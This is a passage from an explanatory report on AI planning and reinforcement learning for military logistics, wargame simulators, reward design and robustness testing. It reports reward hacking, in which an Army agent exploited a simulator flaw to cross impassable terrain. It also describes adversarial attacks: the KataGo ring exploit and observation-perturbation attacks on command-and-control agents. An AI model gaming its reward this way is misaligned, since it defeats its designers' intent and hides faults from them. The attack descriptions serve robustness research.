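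Even then, Walsh and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative to learning, which is to give the solver the rule's plan as a starting point, known as a warm start. Staff would have a usable plan in two seconds, and the solver would improve it for as long as they could wait. Their charts cover only the solver and the rule running separately, so the time saved by combining them is still unmeasured.

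### Why the suitability scores decide little

Walsh and colleagues also scored how well each method suits the task. For each of the 36 pairs of problem characteristic and method capability that the panel called extremely important, they multiplied the two ratings, then added up the results. For example, computational efficiency is paired with tempo, environment change and complexity, each of which rates 2 for the attack plan, so raising a method's computational efficiency rating by one step adds 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points to its score.

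The solver scores 176 and the greedy rule scores 199. The last column shows the same calculation for the ratings that Walsh and colleagues gave AlphaZero.

| Capability | Points per rating step | Solver | Greedy rule | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 16 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Assuredness | 13 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Learning | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Explainability | 8 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
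| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| Soundness | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Optimality | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 176 | 199 | 80 |

The rule's 23-point lead comes mostly from computational efficiency, where it gets the top rating of 4 and the solver gets 0. Those ratings don't match the reasons given for them. According to Walsh and colleagues, the solver's running time grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, which earns a 1 on their scale. The rule's time grows linearly or more slowly, and linear growth earns a 2. With those ratings the solver has 182 points and the rule 187, and a single step on explainability, worth 8 points, would reverse the order. (Mixed-integer programs can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the solver's 0 may be right and the stated reason wrong. The lead would then be 11 points.)

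The hybrid's score of 200 is equally fragile. It equals what the solver would score if it had the rule's computational efficiency (176 + 24). The hybrid beats the rule by one point because it gains 9 points for optimality and loses 8 for explainability. The better argument for the hybrid is that it starts with the rule's plan and can only improve on it.

AlphaZero's score of 80 is too low for a small correction to put it ahead of the solver. Its robustness would have to rise from 0 to 4 and its assuredness from 0 to 3. But the score measures how well a method's general properties fit a task, not how well the method performs. For chess, the same scoring system gives 33 to AlphaZero and 85 to alpha-beta pruning, an older search technique, even though AlphaZero plays better. Walsh and colleagues accept this oddity because they designed the system for real-world uses, where people need to verify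 a method and understand its output. A team could reasonably use the score to draw up a shortlist, but it would have to run the shortlisted methods to choose between them. For the attack plan, the runs were much more informative than the total scores.

### Airlift when routes keep closing

Unlike the attack plan, an airlift plan usually has to change while it is being worked on, because bad weather closes routes, aircraft break down and urgent cargo turns up. Andre Beckus, a machine-learning researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL Airlift Challenge tests AI-based logistics for future operations* that disruptions can stress planning software to its limits.

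The laboratory set up a public competition to look for better methods. *Airlift Challenge* (Delanovic, Chiu and Beckus, 2024) describes a simulator in which aircraft carry cargo between airports along fixed routes. Each airport can handle only a few aircraft at once. Every item has a soft deadline, after which it counts as late, and a hard deadline, after which it counts as missed and the competitor receives a heavy penalty. Routes close at random and new cargo appears without warning.

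Delanovic and colleagues note that a mixed-integer solver has to recalculate the entire plan after a disruption, and that reinforcement learning has shown promise for quick replanning. Their baseline solver didn't scale well and ran only on simple scenarios with a single aircraft. This is weak evidence against solvers in general, because the baseline was a free solver. The attack-plan study used a commercial one and handled 20 aircraft and four tankers, though on a different problem.

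An optimisation method won the competition in both 2023 and 2024. Kolen explains in *Optimizing Dynamic Airlift Operations* (2024) that the first winning system used intelligent solutions to parts of the problem, an approach he calls "build-smart". He switched to "build-fast" for the second competition after realising that points per second mattered more than doing well on any one scenario.

The scoring rules account for much of this. A submission had four hours to work through more than 400 scenarios, and its score was the total of its points on the ones it completed. To finish them all, it had to average less than 36 seconds per scenario, each of which could run for up to 5,000 time steps. A headquarters with an afternoon to plan one large airlift would want a different balance between speed and quality.

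The rules also put learning at a disadvantage. Each episode had a completely new route map, so an agent had to learn to handle networks in general instead of mastering one. Competitors interested in reinforcement learning complained about this, and Delanovic and colleagues concede that real airports stay where they are and real networks change little. Kolen's wins are therefore evidence that fast optimisation copes well with disruption on unfamiliar networks, but a competition on a fixed network might have turned out differently.

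### Placing, dispatching and maintaining equipment

Simple rules fail most clearly when an enemy can predict them. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner who must place 20 military assets at five Indo-Pacific locations before a conflict begins. A greedy rule fills the most valuable base first. When the simulated enemy concentrated on valuable bases, the force's readiness, weighted across the threat scenarios, fell by 57.3 per cent.

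The alternative is hardly more complicated. For each scenario, it multiplies a base's value by the chance that the base escapes the threat. It then averages the results over the scenarios and fills the bases in order, starting with the highest average. A base worth 10 under an expected threat of 0.5 counts as 5, so it ranks below a base worth 7 under an expected threat of 0.1, which counts as 6.3. This method was up to 19.8 per cent more efficient than the greedy rule when some locations were more threatened than others, and using between 5 and 20 scenarios gave most of that gain.

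Another version assumes that the enemy observes where the assets go and adjusts its targeting. The program re-plans against the adjusted threat until the placement stops changing, up to a limit of ten times. When the original threat estimate was deceptive, re-planning raised efficiency by up to 158 per cent over an optimiser that treated the estimate as accurate. It made no difference under two other kinds of threat estimate, and under a fourth the placement sometimes failed to settle.

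Norris and colleagues measure all of this with their own efficiency score, which multiplies readiness by geographic coverage. A rule that ignores coverage is bound to score badly, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages. Their experiments do show that a program can plan against an adaptive enemy without the long training that game-playing agents need.

Learning has done well at dispatching, where each choice affects what is available for the next. Norris and colleagues cite earlier work by Rettke and colleagues on sending helicopters to evacuate casualties. In that work, a program estimated the long-run value of each decision, using an update rule related to the one in the counter game. It did 31 per cent better than always sending the nearest available helicopter, a very simple rule which ignores that this helicopter may be the only one that could reach the next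 casualty in time.

Aircraft maintenance is similar, since sending an aircraft for repair today changes which missions it can fly next month. *Smart Commander* (Si, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chinese universities and aviation institutes, divides the work among four learning agents. One chooses missions for the whole fleet, and the others assign aircraft, schedule repairs and order spare parts. Each agent gets rewards for its own work as well as for the fleet's results, because a decision's effect on the fleet may not show for a long time.

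Si and colleagues report that, in their simulator, this arrangement trained faster and performed better than a single large learning agent, and also outperformed rule-based methods. Their abstract doesn't mention a comparison with a solver. Solvers are still used as an alternative. *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management* (2026), for example, applies one to planning a fleet over several years. Showing that learning is the best method for maintenance would require testing both approaches on the same fleet, with the same failures and time limit.

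### When learning earns its cost

Training an agent takes a lot of computation, but the trained agent needs very little to make each decision. A solver needs no training, but someone has to write down the constraints, and it has to search again whenever the problem changes. Learning therefore best suits decisions that recur often in much the same form and need an answer within seconds, such as rerouting aircraft around a familiar network. It is poorly suited to writing the daily attack plan, but better suited to repairing that plan when a tanker breaks down partway through the day.

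Uncertainty alone does not justify learning. If a planner can describe the main possibilities in 20 scenarios, as in the placement problem, an optimiser can allow for them directly. Learning is easier to justify in dispatching and maintenance, where one chance event follows another and the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to list. It still needs a simulator that produces those events realistically.

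A fair test would give the agent, the rule and the solver the same information and time, and would let the solver start from the rule's plan. It would measure how far each plan falls short of the solver's upper bound. It should also count invalid plans, because some learning methods, including deep Q-learning, can recommend actions that aren't available.

It may also be worth training an agent to work with a solver. Walsh and colleagues point out that a solver's starting plan, or "warm start", can come from any source, human or artificial. A trained agent could propose a plan in seconds, and the solver could then check it against the constraints and improve it. The agent would only need to produce better starting plans than a greedy rule does, and a poor plan would waste some computing time rather than cause a mission to fail.

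## Building the simulator and stating the goal

A learning agent needs a simulator to practise in and a reward to pursue, and for most military decisions someone has to build both.

The Army Research Laboratory looked for a ready-made simulator and didn't find one. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) lists the laboratory's requirements. A program must be able to read the state of the battle and send orders. Battles must run faster than real time, with many running at once on different computers. Developers must be able to randomize the conditions so that the agent doesn't just memorize one battle. The simulator must also represent terrain, movement, visibility, communications and weapons realistically.

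The laboratory adapted two programs that each met some of the requirements on the list. StarCraft II was popular, fast and easy to modify, but its units were science fiction. OpSim, a military planning tool, had realistic units but no connection to learning software.

### How StarCraft II became TigerClaw

Both programs simulate the same fictional battle, TigerClaw, which military experts wrote for a captains' course at Fort Benning in Georgia. A US task force (Blue) with tanks, infantry, artillery and helicopters has to cross a wadi (a dry river bed), destroy the enemy (Red) and seize a piece of ground called Objective Lion.

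The team first drew the battlefield in StarCraft II's map editor. It used the largest map available, 256 by 256 tiles, with a desert surface and a wadi that units could cross at only a few points. The team used the known distance between landmarks to convert game distances into kilometres.

Next, the team turned the game's units into military ones. A siege tank became armour in its mobile form and artillery in its fixed form, and a marine became infantry. Standard military map symbols replaced the game's artwork. The new numbers for each unit came from sources of very different quality.

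| Property | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Speed | The scenario's operations order |
| Weapon range | Open publications, scaled to the map |
| Damage and health | Estimates, chosen to keep the fight balanced |
| Number of weapons | Usually one per unit, far fewer than a real company has |

Damage and health values largely decide who wins a firefight, and the team set them to make the contest even. A win in TigerClaw therefore can't show that a real task force would win, but it can still show whether an agent can learn.

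Either a fixed script or the game's built-in bot controlled Red. The bot launched an all-out attack. It has ten levels of difficulty, and at the highest it uses information that players don't have. Blue's units moved and fired only when the agent ordered them to.

At each step, the agent received 20 small images, 7 of the whole map and 13 of the area on screen, and 13 numbers. It could do nothing, select a unit or the whole army, move, patrol or attack, and it chose a point on the screen for the order.

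StarCraft II normally scores players by the value of their units and buildings. The team replaced this with a simpler reward:

- +10 when a Blue platoon crosses the wadi, and −10 when it retreats back across
- +10 when Blue destroys a Red platoon
- −10 when Blue loses a platoon

If three platoons cross, and Blue destroys four Red platoons and loses two of its own, the reward is 30 + 40 − 20 = 50. The penalty for retreating stops a platoon from earning points indefinitely by driving back and forth. The list has no points for seizing Objective Lion, so a force that crosses the wadi, wins the fight and stops there scores the same as one that completes the mission.

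The team trained the agent with an actor-critic method. One part of the neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the reward. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again. Twenty copies of the agent fought separate battles and pooled what they learned.

After training on 8,000 simulated battles, the agent fought 100 test battles. It earned slightly more reward than a human player and lost fewer Blue units. The comparison is weak because the human played only ten battles. The opponent was always a bot that followed handwritten rules, the same kind the agent had trained against in the same scenario.

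It is also unclear how much practice this took. Goecks and colleagues say elsewhere that their agents needed over 40 million training steps to do well. At their rate of 8 million steps, or 12,800 battles, a day, that is five days and 64,000 battles. The figure of 8,000 may be the number of battles that each of the 20 copies fought.

### Speed against fidelity

OpSim includes fuel, ammunition and the range of each unit's sensors, and it connects to the software in Army command posts. Its developers had not designed it for AI, so the team added a standard interface through which a learning program can read the state of the battle and send actions. The agent received 17 figures, such as damage, location and the enemy units its sensors could detect. It chose from 12 actions, such as moving forward, firing or calling for artillery.

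Here the agent was compared with a set of rules that military experts had written from Army doctrine. Over 100 test battles, Blue lost an average of about 4 units under the rules and 0.4 under the agent, while Red's average losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent did this by fighting only with its tanks and armoured infantry and keeping weaker units away from the enemy. That might not work in a real battle if the enemy went looking for the units left behind.

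Training took 212,000 battles, which 39 parallel copies of OpSim completed in 44 hours. According to Narayanan and colleagues, traditional military simulations run at no more than 20 times real time, so an eight-hour TigerClaw battle would take at least 24 minutes. At that speed, 39 copies would need about three months to run all the training battles at full length.

OpSim was also faster than StarCraft II. Each copy of OpSim finished a battle about every 29 seconds, while each copy of the game took about four minutes. The computers and the length of the battles may have differed, and OpSim didn't have to produce any images. Even so, military simulators aren't always slower than games. Speed depends on how much a program calculates at each step, and some of a game's calculations are only for display.

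More detailed simulators do take more computing. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) connected learning software to AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling), a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator. The agents planned attacks on surface-to-air missile sites and learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of jamming or decoys. But the missions were highly simplified, and Zhang and colleagues could not say how much computing a realistic mission would take, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites.

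They recommend balancing speed and accuracy. The right balance depends on the decision. A program that assigns tankers needs data on how much fuel an aircraft burns, but not on how air flows over the wing. Developers can check whether a fast simulator is good enough by running a sample of plans through both it and a detailed one. If both rank the plans in the same order, the extra detail isn't affecting the choice. If the rankings differ, the developers can look for the missing detail that caused the difference.

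Developers can also use the two kinds of simulator in turn. In a thesis on autonomous air combat, Greco (2026) first uses simple environments to work out what the agent should observe, which actions it should have and how to reward it. Greco then moves the same set-up to a simulator with realistic aircraft dynamics and limits on the aircraft's controls. Design mistakes take much less effort to find in the simple version, but the agent has to train again in the detailed one, and simulated flight still differs from real flight.

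Many researchers can't get the simulator they want. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) describes the options for fighter aircraft. Flight games such as *DCS World* are cheap and let users design missions, but developers can't directly change the physics. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing own powerful, detailed simulators, but most research teams can't use them because their distribution is restricted.

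RAND has given the Air Force similar advice. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, by Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, recommends extending the Air Force's existing simulation tools to work with AI software. The Army team's work on OpSim is a small example of this approach. The team kept the simulator's existing units and physics and added only what a learning agent needed.

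### What noise does to learning

Realism can make a task harder to learn as well as slower to simulate. Walsh and colleagues tested this in a modified version of StarCraft II. Their agent flew one aircraft and had to identify two ground units, one friendly and one hostile. The units drove in fixed, overlapping circles on a map without obstacles.

The game normally labels each unit as friend or foe. Walsh and colleagues hid the label and gave the aircraft a sensor. In the noisy version, the sensor was most accurate close to a unit and was right only half the time at five pixels or more, on a screen 32 pixels wide. The agent earned a reward for five or more correct identifications in a row. Once it had more than ten in a row for one unit, it could earn a larger reward for looking at the other. The test score counted up to ten consecutive correct identifications for each unit, so the maximum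 was 20.

Walsh and colleagues also built an adviser program that already had a table of the sensor's accuracy at different distances. For each place the aircraft could go next, the adviser predicted what the sensor would report and how much that would reduce uncertainty about a unit's identity. It recommended the most informative place, and the agent decided whether to go there.

They trained an agent under each of four conditions. The hours in the table are hours of game time.

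| | Perfect sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Close to 20 after about 50 hours | Still below 10 after 200 hours |
| Agent with adviser | Close to 20 after about 50 hours | Above 10, but slower than with a perfect sensor |

The agent did well with a perfect sensor but never learned to track both targets once the sensor was noisy, probably because the reward became hard to interpret. At long range, the chance of five correct identifications in a row is 1 in 32, so an agent that stays too far away seldom earns a reward, and only by luck. It therefore needs many more attempts to discover that moving closer helps.

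With the adviser, the agent only had to learn when to take the advice and no longer had to discover how the sensor worked. Developers could also fit a different sensor by changing the adviser's table, without retraining the agent from the beginning.

This worked because the adviser had a good description of the sensor's errors. Jamming or bad weather would change those errors, and the adviser would then give confident but poor advice until someone updated the description. The experiment was also far simpler than an AWACS crew's job. Still, it gives developers a good reason to add noise early, before they have built much on an agent that works only with perfect data.

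### Physics is easier to model than an enemy

Engineers can measure a sensor's errors. For example, they can fly an aircraft past a radar at different distances and compare how often the radar detects it with the simulator's results. They can't test an enemy commander's decisions this way, because the enemy won't take part in the trial and may behave differently in a war after seeing what the other side does.

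Zhang and colleagues note that very few real missions have been flown against air defences, compared with the amount of data modern AI systems learn from, and that virtually all of those missions succeeded. Their records therefore contain little information about how a mission fails, and they can't show how an enemy would respond to a tactic nobody has tried.

Modellers therefore have to rely on judgement. For their study of personnel recovery, Walsh and colleagues modelled a contest over an aircrew downed in unfriendly territory. They needed a number between −1 and 1 for the effect of each condition on each action, and another for the effect of each action on what happened next. Experts could choose 0.3 for a low effect, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.9 for a high one. A value of −0.9 meant that Red was highly unlikely to succeed in putting fighter patrols near the site if Blue controlled the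 air.

The program then looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. It calculated that Red should create a no-fly zone and then disrupt satellite communications 66.3 per cent of the time. That figure is less exact than it looks, because its inputs rise in steps of 0.3, and Walsh and colleagues call setting these values "an art". It also depends on the assumption that Red is rational and has the goals the model assigns to it.

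Game-trained agents can train on realistic terrain against an unrealistic enemy. The StarCraft II version of TigerClaw had a realistic obstacle in the wadi, but its Red force either followed a script or launched an all-out attack. Self-play would provide a stronger enemy, but that enemy would still have only the actions the developers had included and would pursue the reward they had written. A more detailed model of tank movement would not make either enemy act more realistically.

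### Turning a goal into a number

Even a perfect simulator would leave open what the agent should try to achieve. Suppose that plan A destroys 10 targets and loses 2 aircraft, while plan B destroys 7 and loses none. A simple reward is:

score = targets destroyed − w × aircraft lost

Here w is the number of targets that one aircraft is worth. Plan A scores 10 − 2w and plan B scores 7, so their scores are equal when w is 1.5. The agent chooses plan A when w is below 1.5 and plan B when it is above. A developer who sets w to 1 instead of 2 therefore changes the plan, perhaps without realising that this was a decision for the commander.

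Both versions of TigerClaw in effect set w to 1, since the penalty for losing a unit equals the reward for destroying one. An agent with that reward would choose plan A.

The formula has another weakness, which a third plan brings out. Plan C destroys 8 targets and loses 1 aircraft.

| Plan | Targets destroyed | Aircraft lost | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 1.5 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
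| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

A commander might reasonably prefer plan C as a compromise, but no value of the weight w makes it the winner, because it beats plan B only if w is below 1 and plan A only if w is above 2. The commander can get plan C by setting a limit instead, accepting at most one loss and asking for as many targets as possible. The risk cap that Walsh and colleagues propose for the master air attack plan works in the same way.

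Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward. A plan that always loses two aircraft has the same average loss as one that has a 20 per cent chance of losing ten and otherwise loses none. With the same penalty for each lost aircraft, the two plans score equally, but few commanders would consider them equal. If large losses are especially bad, the reward has to deduct more for the tenth aircraft lost than for the first.

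Small reward terms can also matter more than they appear to. The OpSim reward gives −1 for losing a unit, and at every step it deducts 0.01 for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. The deduction gives the agent some guidance before any fighting starts. But a unit 10 kilometres away loses 0.1 per step, so waiting there for ten steps reduces the reward as much as losing a unit. An agent could therefore learn to rush into danger to avoid the deduction.

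The weights also don't directly set how a side divides its effort, so a commander who had agreed to them might still be surprised by the plan. In the personnel recovery model, rescuing the aircrew counts for 0.8 and securing their sensitive equipment for 0.2. Yet the program gives 66.8 per cent to a Blue strategy that makes contact with the crew and then goes after the equipment, and only 33.2 per cent to one that sends recovery teams and deals with the threats around the crew. In an equilibrium of this kind, each side picks its percentages to leave the other with no better option, so the percentages don't simply follow that side's own priorities.

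Zhang and colleagues, drawing on their work on attacks against air defences, similarly warn that reward functions can "drastically change AI behavior in often unexpected ways" and that designers must take care to capture both risk and intent.

### When the agent finds a loophole

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The Army Research Laboratory saw this in its early experiments, when an agent found a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. The flaw was serious because the scenario was built around a wadi with only a few crossing points. Much of the problem was choosing a crossing and fighting for it, and the flaw let the agent avoid doing either.

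The reward would not have revealed the flaw. If a forbidden route leads to a higher score, more training makes the agent more likely to take it. Goecks and colleagues say that developers often discover such behaviour only when they examine the trained agent closely, and they consider tools for replaying and viewing its battles essential. They add that a learning agent can also help developers find and fix faults in a simulator.

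Fixing the simulator doesn't help when the reward is wrong. Goecks and colleagues found that their agents would sacrifice units if that raised the final score, which a human commander might not accept. The agents were making the trade that the reward described, not cheating. The team had already included a penalty for losses but found it hard to balance against the other goals. An agent wastes units if the penalty is too small and may avoid fighting altogether if it is too large.

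Writing a better reward requires knowledge of the job. Scholl and colleagues note that people who don't know the field may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so can't write a reward that discourages it. For example, a programmer may see nothing wrong with a tank company that leaves its infantry behind. Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards based on the commander's orders, so that units would stay together, attack their objective as teams and behave in ways that an officer would find reasonable. But each added reward needs its own weight and creates new trade-offs with the others. Alternatively, the agent can learn from human demonstrations or preferences.

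A team can catch some of these mistakes before training starts. It can write out a dozen or so plans by hand, including some deliberately bad ones, and calculate the reward for each. Officers then rank the same plans without seeing the scores. With the TigerClaw reward, a bad plan that crossed the wadi, destroyed the enemy and never went near Objective Lion would score as well as one that took the objective, but any officer would notice the difference.

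## Testing the agent against unfamiliar opponents and conditions

Even with a sound simulator and a sensible reward, an agent's win rate depends on which opponents it is tested against, because it is an average over them. The TigerClaw agent was tested against a familiar kind of bot, so its results are a poor guide to how it would do against an enemy with different tactics.

### Average and worst-case results

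An average score against a test pool can be very misleading. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper wins every game against a pool that always plays rock, but loses every game to anyone who plays scissors.

Exploitability measures this weakness. It is how much a strategy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with optimal play:

exploitability = v* − v(strategy, best opponent)

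Here v* is the average score that optimal play guarantees, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. The other term is the strategy's average score against the opponent that does best against it. The formula applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

| Strategy | Average score against the rock players | Average score against the best opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
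| Always paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, rock and scissors a quarter each | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test pool ranks the three strategies in exactly the wrong order for anyone who expects a clever opponent.

Something similar happens with trained agents. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent to play Leduc, a very small version of poker. It lost an average of 0.72 units a game to a much stronger program. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.39 units a game from it, slightly more than that opponent would win from a player who acted at random.

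Calculating exploitability exactly requires checking every line of play, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. Testers can instead freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal flaw and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because the right opponent can beat either one every time. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning strategy.

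### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

An adversary started from random play and practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but could not read the numbers inside. It played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones because it would have learned little from losing every game.

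The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one found a more serious flaw.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. The table shows how often this worked against the unpatched KataGo. A visit is roughly one position the program examines while searching for a move.

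| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so a longer search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

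The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Because it also beats KataGo, which beats professionals, these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

People can also copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs. People who understood the strategy could adapt it better than the adversary, which won only 6.1 per cent of games against one program it hadn't trained on and 3.5 per cent against another.

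KataGo missed the threat because its network wrongly rated the ring as safe. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so looking ahead gives little warning until it gets close to the capture. Self-play may have left the flaw in place because both players shared it, so neither was likely to try capturing the ring.

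### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The existing adversary soon stopped beating KataGo, except when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it beat the repaired program in 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suspected that the usual type judges groups of stones too locally to recognise a large ring.

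| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four of these adversaries used a form of the ring attack, so the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. Another adversary found a different flaw in the December 2023 version of KataGo. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo.

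The defences did help. The separately trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another comparison, on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version falling from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a known attack takes few resources compared with finding one. But a defended program can beat every old adversary and still lose to a new one, so a test that reuses old attacks will make a repair look better than it is. The newest version the researchers attacked dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

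### AlphaStar's league

Developers can also search for an agent's weaknesses during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. DeepMind's paper *AlphaStar* (2019) explains the problem with plain self-play through rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper against its copy, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the last, but the agent keeps cycling through the same strategies because it forgets how to beat earlier versions.

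Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore set up a league of 12 learning agents, which also played against frozen copies of earlier versions. StarCraft II has three playable races with different units, and each race had four agents:

- One main agent tried to beat everyone. It spent at least 35 per cent of its games on self-play and about half on past members of the league. It used the rest for earlier versions it could no longer beat and for strong exploiters, or for more self-play if there were none.
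- One main exploiter trained only against the main agents, looking for their weaknesses.
- Two league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When a main agent played past members, it met the difficult ones more often. The chance of drawing an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats nine times in ten gets 0.01, so the agent plays the harder opponent 25 times as often.

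An exploiter didn't need to be a good all-round player. Once a main exploiter could beat all three main agents more than 70 per cent of the time, or reached its time limit, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to look for other weaknesses. In a 2019 interview with Rock Paper Shotgun, Vinyals largely credited the exploiters for AlphaStar's habit of plugging a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit.

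In a simplified test with one map and one race, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap that corresponds to winning about five games in six. The final agents, trained for 44 days, placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

That ranking does not show how well AlphaStar would play against opponents who had studied it, or on unfamiliar maps. It played under anonymous names, so opponents could not study it between games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated play. The publisher also changed the game's set of maps a few weeks before the test. The team did not retrain AlphaStar, and had it play only on the four maps, out of seven, that were also in the old set. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who praised AlphaStar's play, said he could still spot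 some of its weaknesses.

More recent evidence on whether a league is worth using is mixed. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated exact exploitability across 7,000 training runs in five games. Methods that train against a mix of past strategies, an idea AlphaStar's league extends, did no better than simpler ones. StarCraft II is far too large for such a calculation, so the finding may not apply there. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training made agents in a fighting game harder to exploit than an agent trained without a learning opponent.

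Plain self-play has mixed results too. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an opponent trained to beat a Liar's Poker agent won about 1 unit a round from an early version and only 0.25 from later ones. But in *PillagerBench* (2025), an agent for team contests in Minecraft practiced against a copy of itself and went from 3 points ahead of a set of built-in opponents to 5.2 behind. That was in a contest where the opponent's strategy mattered a great deal. The same practice helped in another contest, where the opponent's strategy mattered little. A team therefore has to measure how hard its agent is to exploit, because it can't infer this from the training method.

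### Three causes of failure

KataGo lost on a normal board, under the rules it had trained on, because an opponent had searched for a weakness. An agent can also fail when no opponent is looking for a weakness, if conditions fall outside the range it trained on or if rules or equipment change later. A military enemy can cause some failures of both kinds, by searching for the agent's weaknesses or by changing the conditions it faces.

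| Cause | What an enemy can do on purpose | What happens without the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent searches for weaknesses | Practise against a stolen copy or a similar program, or learn from repeated encounters | Nothing, since this cause requires an opponent |
| Conditions outside the training range | Jam sensors, send false data or fight in an unexpected place | Unusual weather or a faulty sensor |
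| Rules or equipment that change | Introduce a new missile, or destroy a runway or a tanker | New rules of engagement or a software update |

The causes can also combine, since an enemy who can change the conditions can look for the most damaging change. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on agents trained for TigerClaw and for a defensive battle at Fort Irwin in California. Their simulated attacker intercepts the data the agent receives about the battle. It calculates whether raising or lowering each value would do more to push the agent away from its preferred action, then shifts every value slightly in that direction.

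In most cases, even very small shifts sharply reduced the agent's reward. One TigerClaw agent sent its forces to places where there was no enemy, and its aviation units, which were essential to winning, finished with an average of 2 per cent of their health. Partly trained agents were less sensitive to these shifts, but they also received less reward when nobody interfered.

This attack requires full access to the agent's network and control of its data, much more than Wang and colleagues assumed. The experiment therefore shows what an enemy could do after a serious security failure, not the effect of ordinary jamming. Red also followed a fixed script.

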